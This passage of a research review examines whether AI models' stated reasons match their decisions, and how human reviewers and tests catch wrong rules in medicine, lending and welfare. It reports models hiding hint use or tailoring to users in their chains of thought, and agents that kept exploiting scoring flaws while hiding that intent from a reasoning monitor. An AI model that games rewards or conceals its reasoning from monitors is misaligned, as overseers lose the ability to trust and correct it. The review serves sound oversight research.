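The strict judge was a language model used to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser method first searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. The large difference between their results for the professor hint suggests that the reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as worked out independently.

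The strict rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate evidently depends so much on the test that it means little without a description of the hints and the judge. The third step of the design also introduces some error, because a model may switch answers for a reason unrelated to the hint, and its explanation can then omit the hint and still be faithful.

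Users often see only the final answer, where acknowledgements were much rarer. In a keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

These hints all led to mistakes. A correct hint would make a model right for the wrong reason, and the evidence on correct hints is more worrying. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern is general, a chain of thought is least informative when the answer is right.

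### What newer tests measure

Models that act as agents also receive information from emails, files and other software. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool.

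Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this was less common when evidence of the preference came through a tool than when it came in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It was also less common for every model when the preference had to be inferred from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

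If half of all answers match the preference and 40% of those disclose the tailoring, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) match the preference without disclosing the tailoring.

Some of the answers that matched the preference without mentioning it may have done so by coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, and each preference had only two sides, so some could match by chance. Gema and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only scenarios in which the model did not commit to a side without the evidence. But if models ignore tool results more often, more of the matches in that setting would be accidental, and the disclosure rate would fall without any unfaithful reasoning.

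OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a leading commercial model released in September 2026. In one test with health questions, researchers inserted a cue that shifted the model's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue. Its final answers did cite the cue more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the tests, the new model's reasoning was a poorer guide to what it had done than its predecessor's, mostly because the reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty.

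GPT-6 Astra can also fill its chain of thought with irrelevant text. OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. The chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, but the model still answered correctly. When chains of thought were about a thousand words or word fragments long, the model followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor.

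But OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal reasoning it needed to complete a task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model's working for a long calculation should therefore be more trustworthy than its reasons for a quick judgement. Many loan decisions may be quick judgements, since a model can compare a few numbers without writing anything down.

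Hints test for only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- **Reasons composed for an answer already fixed.** Researchers test for this with hints.
- **Text that helps the model compute but doesn't describe the computation.** Researchers alter or remove steps and see whether the answer changes as it should.
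- **Reasoning hidden in the choice of words.** Researchers reword the text and see whether performance drops.

Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported a full set of such tests in public documents up to mid-October 2026. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in more powerful models.

One might hope that right answers at least tend to come with faithful reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested this by mapping which written steps logically support which later ones, and then measuring what each step actually depended on:

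unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the information that steps draw from the earlier steps that support them, and D₁ is the information they draw from anything else the model has written. If step 5 follows from steps 2 and 3 but the model's prediction of it also depends on step 1, the extra dependence adds to D₁. On mathematical and multi-step questions, the unfaithful share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. The measure probably also counts some harmless dependence, such as when a step copies its notation from an earlier one. Even so, the results don't support treating a right answer as evidence of faithful reasoning.

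### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Training explains part of this. Models learn to write long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, an attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(r − r̄) × ∇ log p(reasoning and answer, given the question)

The reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. Training weights every step in an attempt by the same number, r − r̄, so any invalid step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the valid ones.

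Rewarding a model for right answers corrects bad reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning produces wrong answers on the training questions. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fifty attempts use a sound method and are always right, and fifty use a flawed method that is right 30 times. The average reward is 0.8. If training scores each attempt relative to that average, a right answer counts +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. The sound method gets 50 × 0.2 = +10 in total and the flawed one gets 30 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.8 = −10, so training favours the sound method. But if the flawed method were right all fifty times, the average would be 1 and every attempt would count zero, so training would favour neither method.

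In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a picture would persuade people to follow a message such as "Make coffee at home". The models tended to say yes if the picture contained something relevant, such as a coffee machine, even when people found the picture unpersuasive. The researchers then trained four models by rewarding correct answers. Three of them were less accurate when this reward applied to both the reasons and the answer than when it applied to the answer alone. The researchers hypothesize that the reward reinforced poor reasons whenever "persuasive" happened to be right.

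Studies have found different effects of rewarding correct answers on the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning. Šekrst and Young both report that in the 2025 hint study, such training improved faithfulness a little before levelling off. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later experiment in which it reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points with no loss of accuracy. The results may differ because the studies measured faithfulness differently. Rewarding correct answers did not make the reasoning reliably faithful in either study.

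An alternative to rewarding only the final answer is to reward each correct step. A person or another model marks the steps separately, so a solution that crosses out the sixes in 16/64 loses marks even though 1/4 is right. Young cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which this method outperformed answer-only supervision in mathematics. Marking steps requires a grader who can recognise a valid one, which is easier in algebra than in medicine.

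Step rewards also don't address valid steps that played no part in producing the answer. The grader checks only the text, so "carry the one" would get full marks whether or not the model carried a one. Step rewards can also make the problem worse. Šekrst describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored the chain of thought of agents that were exploiting flaws in their scoring. Under too much training pressure, the agents learned to keep exploiting the flaws without showing the intention in their reasoning.

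Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the trade-off. They trained models on reasons written by larger models, covering evidence for and against a picture's persuasiveness. After this training, the models' reasons better matched the pictures and the models' own final answers. But these gains traded off against results on a third test, which measured whether a decision changed when the researchers altered the evidence cited for it. Liu and colleagues instead designed training objectives that target the dependence between reasoning steps, and report more faithful reasoning with no loss of accuracy.

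### When the route does not matter

Computer-checked mathematics is the strongest case for ignoring how a model found its answer. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Every line must follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the program rejects the proof if any line does not. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might run as follows:

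1. a = 2m and b = 2n, because both numbers are even.
2. a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. a + b = 2(m + n), which is even.

The model may have found the proof through memory, a lucky guess or a shortcut, and its chain of thought may be unfaithful or even unrelated to the theorem. The proof still completely justifies the theorem for anyone who trusts the checker, whether or not they consider the model reliable.

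People may still want to understand the result. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, points out that AI can now produce mathematical results much faster than people can learn to understand them. That is a reason to study a proof, but not to doubt it. A more practical concern is that the formal statement may not mean what its readers think it means. Someone has to read the statement to check, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

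Yang also gives an example where the argument no longer applies. An AI system proposes a plan for public services in several districts, and software checks a proof that no plan meeting the planners' requirements costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long. The proof is correct, but it assumes the requirements that the residents dispute. They might want a limit on waiting times, in which case the plan was proven cheapest under the wrong requirements.

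A loan decision has the same difficulty. A checker could confirm that the applicant in the earlier example scored above the bank's threshold of 0.5 and that the refusal followed from that. It could not confirm the points an applicant is likely to contest: that the recent defaults are theirs and not those of someone with the same name, that low income should count as heavily as it does, and that 0.5 is the right threshold.

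A diagnosis also differs from a proof in that further evidence can undermine it, whereas a proof stays valid when more axioms are added. A fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray may make pneumonia the most likely diagnosis until another test points to a blood clot. Whether the diagnosis was well supported therefore depends partly on what the system left out, which a list of individually correct steps cannot show.

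Some official decisions can be partly checked. Bench-Capon's pensioner's benefit had six precise conditions, so a program could test a claim against all of them, and it would not matter how a model had reached the same result. Only the facts, such as the applicant's age, would still need checking. Few decisions about credit or treatment have such a complete list of conditions.

If a model's stated reasons didn't lead to its decision, they reveal little about its next one, even if they are valid. For example, a model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode but cite two recent defaults. The defaults are real and would justify the refusal, but the model might then refuse a neighbour who has none.

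## Do human reviewers notice when the reasons are wrong?

Organisations that automate decisions often have a person who can review, correct or stop the machine's decisions, which is usually called human oversight. Like an ordinary test, a reviewer who only compares outcomes can detect a wrong rule only from a case where it gives a different outcome from a sound one.

Suppose the two rules disagree in a fraction d of cases. The chance that n reviewed cases include no disagreement is

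(1 − d)ⁿ

If the rules disagree in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 100 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no disagreement, and one who checks 300 has a 5% chance. Some wrong rules disagree far less often. In the welfare-benefit experiments, a network that ignored age and distance could have been wrong about only five or six of 2,400 ordinary applicants. An official who checked 300 of its decisions would have had about an even chance of finding no mistake.

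These figures assume that the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the wrong decisions would have to check about 1,000 cases, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of catching one. If instead she is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the machine, then in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions she will disagree with it about 60 times and be the one who is wrong in about 50 of them, so her best guess in any disagreement is that the mistake is hers.

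Reviewing more decisions doesn't help if no case has yet arisen in which a bad reason leads to a wrong decision. If every adult customer has a beard, even the longest audit would not expose the cashier who ignores identity cards, but the shop's owner would find out by watching him serve a few people. A reviewer who can see a machine's reasons might spot a bad one before it does any harm. Researchers have mostly tested this on doctors.

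### Clinicians and biased models

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each clinician saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

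One of the three biased models favoured pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another favoured heart failure if the patient was obese, and the third favoured COPD if the X-ray was blurred. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of what had influenced each prediction. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in elderly patients. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of 73.0%.

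| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased models. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. This agrees with the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heat maps made people only slightly more suspicious of a faulty model.

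A clinician might fail to react to such a map because she didn't look at it closely, or because she took the bright patch for a sign of disease that she had missed. She might also recognise that the patch is irrelevant but assume that the model had better grounds. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also measured the harm done by wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians would have objected to a biased model that happened to be right.

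### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as providing the clearest estimate of its size in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table compares the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

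| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time. The AI product didn't exist, so these figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI and may not apply to a real tool.

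Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

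Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That figure is averaged over all six cases, only three of which the researchers had altered. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the average loss on the altered cases was about twice as large. Because the comparison group received good advice rather than none, some of the difference is help that the physicians with flawed advice didn't get, not harm from following it.

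Wrong information from any source might have the same effect. A physician may also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so the result may not be specific to automation. This matters for the choice of remedy, because a warning about AI would do little for people who are misled by wrong information whatever its source.

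In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs, sometimes after seeing what other doctors had prescribed and sometimes after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI's suggestions had a statistically significant influence on the doses, and the other doctors' prescriptions did not. That doesn't prove the AI was more influential, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Adding a simple explanation did not increase the AI's influence, and the doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected them.

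Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The nudge combines a reminder of the model's average accuracy with a colour-coded signal of confidence in each recommendation. Because the physicians receive both together, the trial can't show how much each part contributes.

Information about the particular case may help more. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. However, a record of past performance, like overall accuracy, only counts correct answers. At a hospital where a marker on the X-ray matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, a network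 that relies on the marker would have an excellent record on similar cases, and that record would encourage the doctor to trust it.

### When the machine stops working

In these trials, errors were scattered among correct answers. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system deteriorates and gives reviewers more and more evidence that something is wrong.

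One study asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand. Its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound.

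Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The others had to listen and give an answer before seeing it, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing and often recommend it to keep people thinking for themselves.

The participants' accuracy fell with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Cognitive forcing did not help, as those who had formed their own opinion first got 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% for the others. The first answers they gave without the AI were as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

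Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who noticed that the system was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% there by reversing every recommendation.

The first group of errors would have been hard to detect, given what the participants had heard about the system. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right is

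(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

It makes sense for her to change her answer, but how often they disagreed should have alerted her. She would expect to differ from such an AI on about two recordings in ten, and from one that is always wrong on about eight. The participants apparently drew a different conclusion. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

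Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The higher standard is that the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, and the lower is that they do no worse than the person alone. When the AI worked well, participants missed the higher standard, scoring 81% with a system that was 90% accurate. When it worked badly, they did worse than they could without it.

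The study has clear limits, since a real malfunction would rarely be so sudden or complete and doctors normally have other information about the patient. Still, a subtler fault would presumably be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the task, because they can follow a system's results over thousands of patients. Neely (2026), a consultant commenting on the study in *A human in the loop is not a control*, adds that organisations should slip known errors into reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. To test whether reviewers notice wrong reasons as well as wrong outcomes, organisations would also have to plant correct decisions with bad explanations.

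### What explanations do for a reviewer

Anyone can read a written explanation, so it might help reviewers more than a heat map. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation didn't improve accuracy further (it was 48.8%), but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

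In two further experiments, groups of 20 people received different forms of support. Everyone worked on ten problems, and the AI was right on six of them. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Task and support | Accepted right AI answer | Corrected wrong AI answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
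| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people with written explanations corrected the fewest wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues report that error correction differed significantly between the forms of support, but they give the same test result for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Each error-correction rate also comes from only 80 responses, with 20 people solving four problems each. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that explanations conceal errors on visual tasks.

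The LSAT result is stronger and supports using explanations. People who read the AI's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text. A verbal description of a pattern of shapes is harder to check because the reader has to translate it back into a picture.

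Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5%, higher than with any form of support, if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was clearly high and used the person's answer otherwise. This could help with a network that weighs a hospital marker against a sign in the lungs, because its confidence is lower when the two conflict. A network that uses only the marker would have the same confidence every time, so the program could not use it to select which cases to pass to a person.

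Other experiments have found less benefit from explanations:

- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy did not improve.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.
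- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased response from a language model did no better after the researchers also revealed the model's reasoning. The estimates are so imprecise that they say almost nothing about the size of the effect.

How much a favourable trial shows depends on which advice it tested. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such cases, any explanation that persuades people to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, even if it would persuade them just as well to follow bad advice.

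### Right diagnosis, wrong explanation

Most of these trials test whether people can resist a wrong answer. There is little evidence on whether they notice a wrong reason behind a right answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 real cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

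Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over those without AI and 7.2 points over those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of this advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They also report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

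The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place, including faulty explanations of correct diagnoses. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list of five, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
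| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, which radiologists followed 80% of the time when it was wrong. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses just as often when they saw almost no explanation as when they saw every step.

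The middle column shows how radiologists responded to wrong reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, they agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right. Either they did not notice the faulty reasoning or it did not change their minds. With the other two formats, agreement fell by 9 to 13 points when the explanation was wrong. Some of those radiologists may have noticed the bad explanation and rejected a correct diagnosis because of it, in which case checking the reasons more carefully led to a worse outcome.

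These comparisons are only suggestive, because GPT-4 probably made more mistakes when explaining difficult cases, and different formats had mistakes in different cases. Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of what the radiologists noticed. A radiologist who thinks "this is the right diagnosis, but the third step is nonsense" should still write down that diagnosis, and she would be counted as having followed the AI.

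A better experiment would keep the machine's answer the same and change only the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one. An AI recommended insulin doses and listed how much each fact about the patient had contributed. The researchers shuffled these contributions among the facts, and experts checked that the shuffled explanation did not match any plausible but rare situation. Clinicians then saw the original dose beside the false explanation, without knowing it was false. The test covered only ten cases, and its score combined the accuracy of the clinicians' doses with their confidence. This score can show whether a false explanation affects a decision, but it does not directly measure whether clinicians noticed the explanation was false.

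In experiments, researchers could ask reviewers whether the system's reasoning was sound and whether they would trust it with the next patient. Participants in the dog-breed study answered something close to the second question, but medical researchers have mostly scored the diagnosis.

Reviewers may learn nothing about the system's rule even from an explanation that helps them a great deal. An LSAT explanation lets a reader check that the answer follows from the text, but the model may have reached the answer in a way the explanation doesn't describe, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Such an explanation may be enough for a reviewer who only approves or rejects single decisions, but it isn't enough for one who must judge whether the system should stay in use.

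### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also become worse at the task they are checking. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Schlicker and colleagues cite, studied endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop.

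A reviewer who loses skill makes worse decisions and also finds it harder to detect a wrong rule. When a reviewer who is wrong in 5% of cases checks a machine that is wrong in 1%, about one in six of their disagreements is the machine's mistake. If her error rate rises to 10%, this falls to about one in twelve, and she has even more reason to give way when they differ. An accurate machine also gives her little practice at finding errors.

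In *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) discuss the same worry about stethoscopes that classify heart and lung sounds automatically. They argue that doctors can keep their skill if they compare the machine's output with what they hear themselves. This is similar to the cognitive forcing that failed to improve accuracy in the heart-sound study. Schlicker and colleagues think cognitive forcing may still be worthwhile because doctors keep practising when they must make their own assessment first, although diagnosis takes longer.

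## Which tests and repairs work on a wrong rule?

Reviewers who see one decision at a time seldom detect a wrong rule, so developers have to test the rule itself. They can build test sets for conditions that an expert can name. They can also try the system at an outside site, measure its accuracy on separate groups, edit one feature at a time, and monitor the system after release.

### Trials at an outside site

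In an outside-site trial, developers freeze the model, including its threshold, and run it on cases from a site that supplied no training data. The advantage of this test is that nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues looked good until the researchers tested them on patients from Indiana.

The trial needs correct answers for the new cases, and enough cases of the rarer kind. The Indiana data contained 39 patients with pneumonia. If a network detected 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 39) ≈ 0.125), so a modest drop could be due to chance. Even a clear drop doesn't show what caused it, and the trial can't detect a shortcut that works at both places.

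### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Suppose a system is right in 95% of all cases, but in only 40% of cases from a group that makes up 5% of the total. If a is its accuracy on everyone else, then

0.95 = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × a

so a = 0.93 / 0.95, or about 97.9%. Among 1,000 people, the system makes 30 mistakes about the 50 in the small group and 20 about the other 950. Even if it were wrong about everyone in the small group, its average would still be 93%.

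Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. To look for a shortcut, researchers usually define groups by both the right answer and the suspected feature, such as sick patients whose X-rays lack the marker. Waterbirds, a standard test, uses pictures of land birds and water birds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training reached 90.7% accuracy on average but 64.9% in the worst group. When the background matched in every training picture, the figures were 74.8% and 46.4%.

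Someone has to choose the groups and label each test case. Two possible answers and ten yes-or-no features make 2,048 groups, most of them nearly empty. A low score on one group doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, since that group's cases may be harder.

### Editing one feature

Another test is to change a single feature, keep everything else fixed and count how often the answer changes. Bench-Capon found his networks' faulty age thresholds this way. In the earlier example of a network whose answers always match a marker on the X-ray, swapping the marker would change the answer for all 1,000 patients, but it would change none for a network that used only the sign in the lungs. This test can be run without knowing the correct diagnoses, and it works even at the hospital where the network has an excellent record.

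Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, removed features instead of swapping them. They added four measurements of iris flowers to data on breast tumours, matched so that the flower measurements helped predict the diagnosis. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed these measurements from the test cases. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, propose altering the area around the lungs in an X-ray while keeping the lungs fixed, then counting how often the diagnosis changes.

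To test a feature by editing it, somebody must first suspect the feature and be able to change it without changing anything else. A text tag is easy to swap, but the graininess of a hospital's images is hard to change. Edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a loan applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment. If the model infers age from years of employment, editing only the age will understate how much the model relies on age.

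### Monitoring after release

After release, developers can keep comparing the system's answers with what turns out to be true. Suppose a hospital checks 50 cases a week and the error rate rises from 5% to 10%. The hospital should then expect five errors a week instead of two or three, but even at the old rate, about one week in ten would have five or more. Over eight weeks it should expect about 40 errors instead of 20, and a total that high would almost never occur at the old rate, but by then the system has been making worse decisions for two months.

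A faster check is to track the system's inputs and outputs, such as the share of patients it flags, because these are available immediately. They can also change when nothing is wrong with the system, such as during a flu season.

Some outcomes never become known. A bank learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, so monitoring can't count the good applicants the bank turned away. Monitoring can also make a dangerous rule look correct. And it would have exposed the pneumonia model's asthma rule only after a hospital had used the rule to send patients home.

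### How the repairs work

Once a test has exposed a shortcut, developers can try to train it out. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g

In the X-ray example, the marker rule is right for 95% of patients at the training hospital but wrong for everyone whose marker is misleading, so its worst-group error is 100%. A rule based on the sign in the lungs is wrong for 10% of patients in every group. Ordinary training favors the marker rule because it has the lower average error. Group DRO minimizes worst-group error, so it favors the lung rule, but it needs a label on every training example that records whether the shortcut is present.

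Ross and colleagues instead penalise reliance on parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

Σₙ −log p(correct answer for n) + λ₁ × Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ × Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers. In the second, A_nd is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input changes the model's log probabilities pₙₖ for the possible answers k. λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty. The last term penalizes large weights.

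Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. Accuracy fell to 55%, from 96% on ordinary digits, and the penalty restored it to about normal. In a simpler task, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough if training used them at every step.

They also tried the method without any marks to start from. They trained one network, marked the inputs it relied on most as irrelevant, and trained another. The second network reached normal accuracy on the digits. Repeating this gives several models that rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them.

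Marking a region works well when the shortcut is a tag in a corner, but poorly when it is a blur or a colour cast over the whole picture. It also can't separate a shortcut from a real sign in the same place. For example, Batchuluun and colleagues train networks to produce heat maps that resemble masks of the lungs, but a chest tube lies inside such a mask, so a network could still rely on it. They measure success partly by how much of the heat map falls outside the lungs. The training directly reduces this amount, so a low value is weak evidence that the network's rule has changed.

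Other repairs work on the model's activations. Suppose the vector v, with length 1, is the direction in which activations shift when the shortcut is present. Projection replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − v vᵀ(h − z)

where z is the average activation for examples without the shortcut. If h is (3, 5), z is (2, 1) and the shortcut lies along the second axis, the result is (3, 1). The later layers then receive the same value on that axis for every picture. A related method leaves the activations alone and adds (∇ₕf · v)² to the loss, which penalises the model if its output f changes when h moves along v.

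To estimate v, researchers need some examples with the shortcut and some without it. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reduces the labelling work by starting with a few known examples and ranking all the others by vᵀh. A person checks the top-ranked pictures, and the researchers use the corrected labels to estimate v again.

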